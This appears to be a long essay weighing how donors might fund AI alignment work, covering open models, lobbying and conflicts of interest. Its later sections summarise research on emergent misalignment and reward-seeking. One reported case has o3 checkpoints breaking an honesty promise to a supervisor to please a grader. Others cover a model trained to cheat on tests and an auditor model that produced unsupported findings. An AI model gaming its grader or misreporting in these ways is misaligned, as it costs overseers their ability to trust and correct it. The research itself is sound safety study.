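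Papers that are each correct can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they are all misleading could be one in ten. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions.

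Irving and Pfau, two of Resolution's founders, helped write the paper, and Resolution cites it when it concedes that automation may not work in time. Theory offers a partial answer, since one strong theorem could replace many overlapping experiments, but someone would still have to judge whether its assumptions fit a real neural network. Debate does not yet solve the problem either, because existing versions have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Resolution therefore has to solve part of this problem to know whether its own automated research is sound.

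Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that such an effort can succeed. In an August 2026 debate with Irving, he said that existing human institutions probably could not align superintelligence (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*). Irving strongly disagreed.

### The shortage of senior researchers

Few alignment researchers have the experience to found or lead a team, and Resolution admits that it may worsen this shortage by recruiting the people other new organisations need. It does not plan to hire those who still need substantial mentoring, so it would hire senior researchers without training many replacements. The founders hope to offset this by working with organisations that do train people, sharing tools where security allows, and encouraging donors to support smaller groups.

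The shortage of researchers also limits what a larger gift could achieve. If AI agents learn to do reliable research with little supervision, a laboratory of 80 people could use $1 billion of compute well. Until then, much of any extra money would go into competing for the same few researchers.

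## The case for building on open models below the frontier

A nonprofit working some months behind the frontier could adapt other developers' models or train its own, and either would cost much less than frontier training. The choice depends partly on how much the researchers need to know about a model's training history.

### What a fully open model adds

Researchers can seldom tell from a model's weights alone why it came to behave as it does. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, and none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

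If a model keeps saying that it is probably being tested, researchers who have its training data can search it for published descriptions of similar tests that the model might have learned from. Finding such documents would not prove that they caused the behaviour, but the researchers can then repeat the training without them, keeping everything else the same, and see whether the new model still recognises tests.

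Checkpoints can make the repeat much cheaper. If the behaviour first appeared nine-tenths of the way through pretraining, researchers could restart from a checkpoint just before that point and pay for only the last tenth of the run. This would test only the documents from that last tenth, since the checkpoint would already reflect the effect of the earlier ones.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit that began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord, built its Pythia models for such work. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists them among the main fully open models for research. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints from the training of each. In one experiment, its researchers repeated the last part of training with masculine pronouns in the data changed to feminine ones, which made the models' answers less stereotyped.

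### Laboratories that already publish everything

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit founded in 2014 by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, comes closest to a working version of this design. The largest model in its Olmo 3 family has 32 billion weights. The ATOM Project, in *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, called it the best fully open language model so far. The project campaigns for American open models, and Ai2's chief executive at the time was a signatory.

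Researchers can download Olmo 3 as it stood after each stage of training. After pretraining, the family splits into branches, one of which goes to reinforcement learning without first training on examples of good answers. Comparing the branches helps to show which behaviors come from reinforcement learning and which from the examples. Yuan He, formerly of the University of Oxford, used Olmo to study how the frequency of names in pretraining data affects a model's knowledge. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) quotes him as saying that the work depended on Olmo being fully open.

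In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation awarded Ai2 $75 million for the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure project (OMAI), and NVIDIA added $77 million, according to Ai2 (2025). The project's computing cluster near Austin, Texas, began operating in May 2026. OMAI's $152 million is nearly as much as Resolution's $160 million grant, but its main purpose is to build models for fields such as biology, energy and materials science. Alignment researchers benefit from the project but have little say in what Ai2 trains.

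Ai2 has also struggled to keep its staff. GeekWire reported that its chief executive and some of its top researchers left for Microsoft in March 2026. Nathan Lambert, who had worked on Olmo's post-training, also left Ai2. He now runs Trillium Labs, a nonprofit launched in October 2026 that specialises in post-training. Trillium plans to study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

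Trillium's subject is becoming expensive to study. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Lambert cited an estimate that post-training, including reinforcement learning, had grown from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining had shrunk from 67% to 7%. He warned that outsiders were losing the ability to do complete, frontier-style post-training, much as they had lost the ability to pretrain by early 2023, though he thinks enough money and commitment could solve this. A laboratory that saved money on pretraining by downloading open weights might therefore still need a large budget to study how reinforcement learning changes them.

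Apertus is a publicly funded open model from Switzerland, and its larger version has 70 billion parameters. A public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models are now about two to six months behind the best publicly available models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index that rates old and new models on the same scale.

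The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, 29 days later, the same model was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lags could be longer. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, a difference in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

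The lag looks longer on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that combines 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo follow a similar pattern:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
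| DeepSWE, a common coding test | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Amazon's own unpublished coding tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

Both open models beat the closed ones on the common test but did much worse than them on the tasks that Amazon had kept out of training. This fits Bengio's suspicion that developers of open-weight models train them too closely to standard tests. A laboratory should therefore choose its model by testing it on the behaviour it wants to study, since a standard test score may overstate what the model can do.

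All these figures are for open-weight models, and fully open ones are further behind. In *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert described Olmo as "obviously" far from the frontier, even among models of similar size, and the strongest models are much larger. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, about 34 times as many as the largest Olmo 3. A large gift could pay for a stronger model with a complete training record.

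### What a stronger fully open model would cost

Arcee, a San Francisco company with 30 staff, provides a low reference point for cost. It spent about $20 million on Trinity Large, a model that has 400 billion weights and uses 13 billion of them for each token. VentureBeat reported that pretraining took 33 days, and Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking* lists the hardware as 2,048 NVIDIA B300 chips. Data Phoenix reported that Arcee spent the $20 million over six months, which suggests that the money covered more than the pretraining run.

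Arcee also published a checkpoint from the ten-trillion-token mark, before the model was trained on any examples of how to behave as an assistant. Reaching that point took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, using the rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per token for each weight in use. Training the trillion-weight model used as an example at the start would take about 150 times as much compute.

The price of one successful model excludes the exploratory experiments behind it, which Ai2 estimates can take up 82% of a training effort. If a final run cost $20 million and accounted for the remaining 18%, the whole effort would cost about $110 million. Ai2 argues that publishing the experiments spreads this cost because other laboratories need not repeat them.

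The ATOM Project estimates that a laboratory needs at least 10,000 leading chips and a team of fifty to a few hundred people to train top open models in a range of sizes. It gives no total in dollars, but at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, 10,000 chips would cost about $260 million a year before salaries. Spread over five years, a $1 billion gift would cover about three-quarters of that cost, and a $10 billion gift would cover more than seven times as much as needed. The project calls for several such laboratories in the United States, so they can learn from one another, and names philanthropy as one possible source of funding. It warns against dividing the chips among many small projects, none of which could train a leading model.

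These figures may already be too low. The project made its estimate in August 2025, when the leading open models had roughly 100 to 600 billion weights. Ergo is about twice the size of the largest of those models.

### Whether the findings would carry over

If Bengio is right that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, a laboratory several months behind the frontier would discover them only after companies had released the models that posed them.

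The short lag is a partial answer. Ergo scores about as well as Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026, so researchers can now inspect the internals of a model with roughly the abilities that companies were selling six months ago. Any danger that depends on general ability alone should be present in that model, but dangers that come from a particular company's training may be absent, because two models with the same score can have learned from very different data and graders.

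Reinforcement learning makes this more worrying because companies now spend heavily on it but publish little about their methods. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A nonprofit without millions of users could not reproduce that training or any bad behavior it caused.

The laboratory could test whether a finding carries over to frontier models by treating it as a prediction. If removing certain training documents stopped an open model from recognising tests, the laboratory could publish the list and ask a company to try the same change. The company would still have to cooperate, but testing a specific remedy would cost it far less than a long search. Such tests would also show how quickly findings from older models go out of date, which matters more to this design than how far open models lag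 behind the frontier.

### Who else would use the weights

A company can block a customer who misuses its model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and anyone with a copy can try to train away the model's refusals. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could already turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. The attacks worked on six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each.

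The extra harm from one more open model depends on what attackers can already download. A fully open model weaker than GLM 5.3 would add little to what they have. This argument weakens as the laboratory succeeds, because a model more capable than any other open model would give attackers something new. Open models are still some way behind the best closed ones at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag there than Epoch AI's four-month average for general ability.

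Publication also helps rival developers. Ai2 sees it as an advantage that others can build on its methods, but these include companies racing to make more powerful AI. Its Olmo Hybrid model, for example, matched earlier models with about half the training data in some cases. A company could use that efficiency to build a stronger model. An alignment laboratory that trained its own models would make similar discoveries and would have to decide which to publish.

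Lambert replies that openness has driven much of the progress in AI, including safety work, and that closed development concentrates control of the technology in a few hands. These points concern AI as a whole and don't show that a particular release does more good than harm. A laboratory could instead keep a complete record of its training and share the weights only with vetted researchers. It could still trace behaviours and repeat runs, and attackers would get much less. But it would need to guard the weights, and fewer outsiders could check its results.

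### How long companies will keep publishing

A laboratory that only adapted other developers' models would rely on those developers to keep releasing them, and the best open models now come from China. By August 2025, more than 40% of the new adapted language models appearing on Hugging Face each month were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, according to the ATOM Project. Researchers had also used Qwen models for most of their work on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. If Alibaba and Moonshot stopped publishing weights, much of this research would have to continue on ageing models.

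Politics or a lack of funding could also interrupt the supply of open models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in mid-2026 and decided against it. The United States has also tightened its chip controls, which could slow the Chinese developers. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert says it is unclear who will pay for the next generations of open models.

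Existing licences are a smaller problem. Many open-weight models have licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute them. Some recent licences, such as Kimi K3's, require a separate agreement with businesses that earn more than $20 million from serving the model. A research laboratory would be unlikely to earn that much from serving it.

A laboratory that had downloaded a model could keep studying it, but the model would become increasingly outdated. Switching to Ergo would currently mean using a model about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon could also stop publishing its models. Training a fully open model is more expensive than adapting an existing one, but it would protect the laboratory from such decisions and give other researchers a model they could keep using.

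## The case for spending the money elsewhere

Some donors who share the laboratory's aims would rather fund lobbying or hundreds of small research projects. Others fear that a new laboratory would speed up the race between AI companies, or that it could not freely criticise those companies if its funding came from their shares.

### Making safety methods compulsory

A laboratory might discover a safer way to train models, but it could not make any company use it. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies will skip methods that slow them down or reduce their profits. Every advance therefore remains "effectively optional" until a law requires it. Laws that required testing or made companies liable for harm would also slow development and give researchers more time.

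The companies' conduct lends this some support. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging.

Very little money goes into lobbying for such laws. According to the forum post, the AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the largest safety lobbying group spent $310,000. That year the research nonprofit FAR.AI raised over $30 million, and Coefficient Giving awarded nearly $40 million to MATS, a fellowship for safety researchers. The post found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient's AI safety fund made in 2025, but a commenter listed several it had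 missed, and the author conceded that searching for the word "policy" had been a poor method. The lobbying figures also leave out other political work, such as an advocacy organisation that Anthropic gave $20 million to start.

Supporters of spending on public and political campaigns have sketched how it could absorb billions. For scale, Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion. The money would pay for films, advertising, election campaigns and lobbyists, which existing industries can supply immediately, whereas only a few thousand people work on AI risk. The campaigns would aim to get people who mildly support AI rules to vote on the issue, which voters ranked near the bottom of 30 in a spring 2026 Yale poll. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also faults the field for raising the alarm before it had built a broad coalition.

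The gap in lobbying budgets is good evidence that the first few tens of millions of dollars spent on lobbying would have a large effect, but it is weak evidence about the effect of $1 billion. Spread over five years, a gift of that size would provide $200 million a year, about twice what the industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025. One adviser to donors estimates, in a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, that some gifts to politicians and campaign committees do five times as much good as gifts to the best lobbying groups, but he does not compare them with research. Much of the new money could not go to lobbying, because US law restricts what charities and private foundations may spend on it.

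A law also cannot require methods that do not yet exist. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If he is right, a law demanding adequate safeguards would in effect require companies to slow down, and somebody would still have to develop the safeguards.

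In *Where I am donating in 2024*, Michael Dickens favours campaigns to pause or slow AI because he thinks alignment research may well not succeed before superintelligent AI arrives. By contrast, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers, Yoshua Bengio says he does not expect enough regulation in time, even though the companies ask for it. Both fears may be justified, which is a reason for a donor with billions to pay for both alignment research and campaigns to pause or slow AI.

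Advocacy can also backfire or come too late. A commenter on Dickens's post complained that the campaign group PauseAI had made confident claims that anyone familiar with cybersecurity would reject, and that such people would then dismiss its other warnings. Most of the new fortunes cannot be spent until 2027, and Congress may have settled important questions by then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an October fight over a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which he judged "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law.

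### Another developer in the race

A nonprofit that trained frontier models would also be another frontier developer. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that OpenAI's creation probably started a race with DeepMind, and critics accuse Anthropic of accelerating it. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that without trust in Anthropic's leaders, supporting the company only meant "adding another player to an AI arms race". An April Fools' post, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, jokingly urged them to found a safer laboratory in which a nonprofit board would oversee a company, a structure OpenAI already had.

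A new developer could speed up the others. Its engineers would learn to manage very large training runs, and some would later take that skill to a company. It might publish methods that improved everyone's models. Rivals that feared being overtaken might release models sooner or drop precautions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a feedback loop in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

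Competition for chips and staff is less clearly harmful. Companies could not use the chips that the nonprofit rented, at least until manufacturers made more to meet the demand. Hiring engineers away from companies would slow them a little, but hiring from other safety groups would only move safety work from one place to another.

A simple model shows what the laboratory would have to achieve. Suppose that D months remain before AI becomes so dangerous that safety methods must work. The field makes safety progress at a rate of k per month, and the laboratory would add a net rate of a. But its existence would bring the dangerous date forward by t months. Without the laboratory, the field would have made kD of progress by that date. With it, the total would be (k + a)(D − t), which is larger only if

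a/k > t/(D − t).

If three years remained and the laboratory shortened that time by one month, it would have to raise the field's rate of progress by about 3% to make up for the loss. If it shortened the time by six months, it would have to raise the rate by 20%. If one year remained, a one-month loss would require a 9% increase.

Nobody has measured any of these four quantities. Forecasts of D differ by years. There is no agreed unit for safety progress, so k and a are hard to define. The best available figures for t are guesses. In a 2023 online exchange, a critic of Anthropic guessed that the company had brought powerful AI three to five months closer. His opponent replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring powerful AI forward by the same amount, and that each extra developer mattered less once ChatGPT had drawn money and talent into the field. On that reasoning,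 one more laboratory in 2027 would matter even less.

The model also treats every month as equally useful. If some dangers appear only in the most capable AI systems, the last months before the deadline would be the most valuable to researchers. Losing one of those months, which governments would lose too, would then do more harm than the formula estimates.

Bengio answers in his open letter that LawZero has no shareholders and is "running our own race", towards AI that stays under control. A laboratory that sold nothing and never announced that it had caught up would give companies less cause to hurry. But if Bengio's method made models more capable, as he expects, and he published everything, the leading companies could use it to go faster. The laboratory's effect on the race would therefore depend heavily on what it published.

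Anthropic defends its own place in the race differently. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that a careful and successful company makes others compete on safety, a "race to the top". Critics have lost patience with this argument. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026, accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. A nonprofit that only studied companies' models, as Resolution plans to do, would avoid most of this dispute.

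### One laboratory or hundreds of grants

Researchers disagree about what kind of idea will solve alignment, or whether any will, so some donors would rather back many groups than one. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, takes this approach. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans, then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. The fund has £27 million from governments, charities and companies, and typical grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

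The winners come from fields that a single laboratory might never recruit from. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and when a system should deliberately forget what it has learned. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers produce good models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible models will result. The Stanford method should make the outcome follow a known probability distribution. LawZero also won a grant to help models judge which web sources are reliable.

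Variety matters because approaches inside one organisation may fail together. If ten approaches each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Suppose instead that all ten depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being wrong, and that none can work if it is. The chance of at least one success then falls to about 45%, even though each approach still has a 10% chance overall. Resolution's founders would answer that a large organisation gains more from combining ideas than it loses in this way, but neither side has evidence on the size of that gain.

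Small grants could not currently absorb a very large gift. If the Alignment Project's whole £27 million fund went to its 60 winners, the average grant would be £450,000, or about $600,000. Supporting the 41 rejected finalists at the same rate would have cost only another £18 million. A gift of $1 billion would pay for more than 1,600 such grants, about twice the number of applications. Donors would have to attract many more good applicants or make much larger grants, and each application takes time to judge. Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution was more than four times the Alignment Project's entire fund.

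Some research is also too expensive to divide. OpenAI gave the project £5.6 million, and in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* it praises outside work on ideas that do not depend on the companies' methods, but says that companies are uniquely placed to do research that requires frontier models and a lot of compute. This division of labour, which supporters of an independent laboratory want to change, would leave outsiders with theory and small experiments, and the companies with most studies of the systems that people use.

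### Criticising the companies behind the money

A laboratory funded with Anthropic shares might hesitate to publish something that hurt Anthropic. The donor could apply pressure by choosing trustees, complaining about a report or declining to renew a grant. Even without such pressure, the laboratory could have a conflict of interest if its own wealth depended on the share price. If it held a $10 billion endowment entirely in Anthropic shares, a report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost it $500 million, a full year's spending at a 5% payout.

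Bass (2026) applied this reasoning to METR in a September post on X, calling the evaluator "on Anthropic's payroll". He says that Dustin Moskovitz's foundation holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and that its money reaches METR through other organisations. His figure is unconfirmed, and METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives. An indirect link to an investor's foundation is also very different from being paid by Anthropic. The concern applies more directly to Resolution, which Moskovitz supports through Coefficient Giving.

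Yet Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Moskovitz himself has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic and AI in general are advancing too fast for society to control, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). So some people who depend on money from Anthropic shares still voice concerns about the company in public. However, signing a statement is easier than publishing damaging test results for a particular model, and outsiders cannot count the results a laboratory does not publish.

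Other critics think the money leads safety groups to exaggerate the danger of AI. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI's dangers. A group could exaggerate the danger of AI in general while being too lenient towards one company. Spending the money on politics would not remove the suspicion, since Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a political committee that campaigns for AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

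Donors also influence the field by choosing whom to support. People who made their fortunes at Anthropic may prefer technical research that assumes companies will keep building more powerful AI, and pass over groups that want those companies to stop.

A laboratory could reduce these conflicts, but each safeguard has a drawback. Selling donated shares promptly would end the laboratory's own dependence on the share price. It would also protect the budget from a fall in that price. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading to nearer $1 trillion by late November. But the sale would achieve less if the laboratory still relied on yearly grants from a foundation that kept its shares.

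An unrestricted endowment would remove the fear of losing the next grant, because the donor could not take the money back or direct its use. But it would provide only about a quarter as much each year as the same gift spent over five years. A donor could instead pay the whole five-year budget at the start, though the laboratory would need to please funders again as the money ran out.

Independent trustees could protect the right to publish if most of them held no AI shares and the donor could not dismiss them. Such trustees may be hard to find, because many people who understand frontier AI have worked for the companies that build it or invested in them. The Alignment Project separates donors from decisions in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic contribute to it, but a government institute runs the selection process, which OpenAI says its grant does not influence.

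### Earning revenue

Some people in AI safety think founders choose the nonprofit form out of habit and should look for customers first. A company can use shares to raise capital and attract staff. It learns within days whether customers want its product, whereas a nonprofit may wait three to twelve months between fundraising rounds. A company also does not have to compete for the attention of a few overworked grantmakers. Apollo Research, for example, began as a nonprofit and later created a company, partly to grow.

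Supporters of this view argue that faster growth can outweigh the tax advantage of being a charity. At the 35% rate that now caps the US deduction for top earners, a donor can give about 54% more for the same personal cost. If an organisation had a 10% chance of growing tenfold by becoming a company, and otherwise stayed the same size, its expected size would rise by 90%. The 10% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that an organisation's usefulness grows in proportion to its size, which may not be true of a safety group whose customers want something other than safety work.

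Much alignment research helps people whether or not they pay for it, so customers have less reason to buy it. Even those who favour companies accept that donations should fund work that nobody would buy. LawZero might find buyers for its guardrail, but few companies would pay for proof that their best-selling model deceives users. A laboratory could sell monitoring tools and use donations for the rest of its research. This would make it less dependent on donors, but its largest customers might be the companies it most needed to criticise.

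## How much alignment research needs frontier-scale training

A laboratory that trains frontier models is the most expensive of the designs, so it makes sense only if cheaper research cannot answer some important questions about alignment. Recent studies allow a rough test of whether this is true because they needed very different resources. Some used only mathematics. Others trained small models from scratch or altered open-weight ones, and a few depended on checkpoints or training records that only an AI company had. The most demanding kind of study would change one thing in a full frontier training run and compare the result with an unchanged run.

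### Bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training

A model trained to give one narrow kind of bad answer may start behaving badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found this effect in models they had trained to write insecure code.

Anyone with the hardware to fine-tune a large open-weight model can study the effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried to correct it by "steering", which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. They used a pattern for honesty taken from the original model.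 Depending on the method, steering cut the misaligned rate to 24.2% or 20.8% and raised the honesty score above the original model's. The original model's pattern still worked, which suggests that the fine-tuning had not changed how the model represents honesty.

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in models with as few as half a billion weights, about 140 times fewer than Llama-3.3-70B. This is the clearest case of a finding that holds in both small and large models.

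The form of the misbehaviour depends on the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training causes broader misbehaviour, because each explanation rests on a different combination of data, models and training methods. Many matched experiments on small models would do more to settle this than one experiment on a very large model. The paper's benchmark is a step towards such experiments because it pairs each harmful dataset with a similar harmless one.

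### Changing what a model reads in pretraining

Bengio argues for frontier training partly because some remedies must begin in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested one such remedy on small models. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from stories and articles about misbehaving AI.

The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained the first on ordinary text and the second on ordinary text without documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems making bad choices for one model and good choices for the other. Each model then answered 4,174 questions that offered a good and a bad course of action. In one question, an AI designing its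 successor could make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Training data | Questions covered by the artificial documents | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

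A model guessing at random would choose the bad option half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that bad examples do harm. The falls to 9% and 6% are much too large to be explained by guessing. But these results measure what the model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which may differ from what the model would do as an agent.

The benefit persisted after post-training. All four models received the same post-training, and the researchers then told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model pretrained on ordinary text still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included good examples. This is close to a fair test of whether a pretraining remedy adds anything to post-training. But the safety data in post-training was mostly about misuse, such as requests for toxic content, and data about deception and power-seeking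 might have narrowed the gap.

Other results weaken the case for a laboratory that trains from scratch. Adding the good examples only in the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit, so researchers could start from a nearly finished model. Each full run took about 20,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $60,000 at $3 an hour. It used about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/5,000 of the compute in the trillion-weight example at the start.

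Results from an early stage of training can mislead. After post-training, the model trained on extra examples of bad AI unexpectedly behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress a behaviour more easily when the model has learned it clearly. Frontier post-training also includes much reinforcement learning on long tasks, which this experiment did not, so it is not yet known whether the 25-point benefit would persist. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), on removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data, likewise treats the extension to alignment as a hypothesis.

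### What company checkpoints revealed

A "reward-seeking" model works out what its grader rewards and does that, even if its users or developers want something else. The problem is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

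The researchers generated thousands of fake news articles, memos and papers. In one set, the grader preferred behaviour X and OpenAI's leaders preferred behaviour Y. The other set reversed the preferences. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and calculated

gap = R(grader prefers X, leaders prefer Y) − R(grader prefers Y, leaders prefer X),

where R is the rate at which the model does X. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. Comparing the two copies cancels out any liking the model already had for X. The team first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right one.

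They then applied it to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the job, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. At an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. Someone who studied only the earlier checkpoint would have found a mild effect and missed how quickly it was growing. These checkpoints had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that customers used.

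The experiment took little compute. Each fine-tuned copy was trained on about 20 million tokens, less than a twenty-thousandth of the number used for each of Tice's models. The checkpoints were harder to get, and Apollo Research could study them because OpenAI collaborated on the paper. The team also tested an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, whose average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests. Outsiders can therefore study how cheating encourages reward-seeking, but they need a company's checkpoints to see how reward-seeking grows during a real frontier training run.

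*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on checkpoints of Olmo 3, a fully open model, from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the same growth. The study was one participant's project on a training course. Because Olmo 3 differs from o3 in both training and ability, the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. It does show the risk of relying on open models, since a laboratory with only Olmo to study might have concluded that reinforcement learning does not cause reward-seeking.

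Models do not always reveal reward-seeking in their written reasoning. In tests, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30–32% of attempts but acted to please them in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, altering the internal pattern that represented the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training score. Such experiments require the model's weights and a record of its training, but no new frontier-scale training run.

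Some useful work on company models needs even less. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Anthropic's Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Their early attempts failed because the auditor learned to produce alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. It improved when a judge compared pairs of investigations and some of the models it investigated had no hidden behaviours. A nonprofit could try the same training on an open-weight model.

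### Why more varied training may encourage reward-seeking

Theory offers one possible reason why o3 and Olmo 3 gave different results. *Physics of RL* describes a simple mathematical model of a system that reasons about its grader on a fraction p of its attempts at a task. Its average score is

p × s + (1 − p) × l,

where s is its score when it reasons about the grader and l is its score when it relies on skills specific to the task. Reinforcement learning increases p as long as s is larger than l. But training also improves the specific skills. If l catches up with s while p is still tiny, reward-seeking never takes hold.

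The number of different tasks can decide this race. A habit of asking what the grader wants may help on every task, whereas a trick for one task usually helps only there. In the simulations, the number of tasks at which reward-seeking wins follows roughly a power law,

N ≈ c × p₀⁻ᵏ,

where p₀ is how often the system reasons about its grader before training, and c and k are positive constants. If p₀ is ten times smaller, the training needs to include more tasks by a fixed multiple. *Physics of RL* treats this as a hypothesis, because the model assumes that reward-seeking helps from the start and carries over well between tasks.

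Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since developed a more general framework that breaks down the training pressures that make a trait more or less common (*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Apollo Research, 2026). They tested it on several models and training methods. It predicts that if compute stays fixed, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

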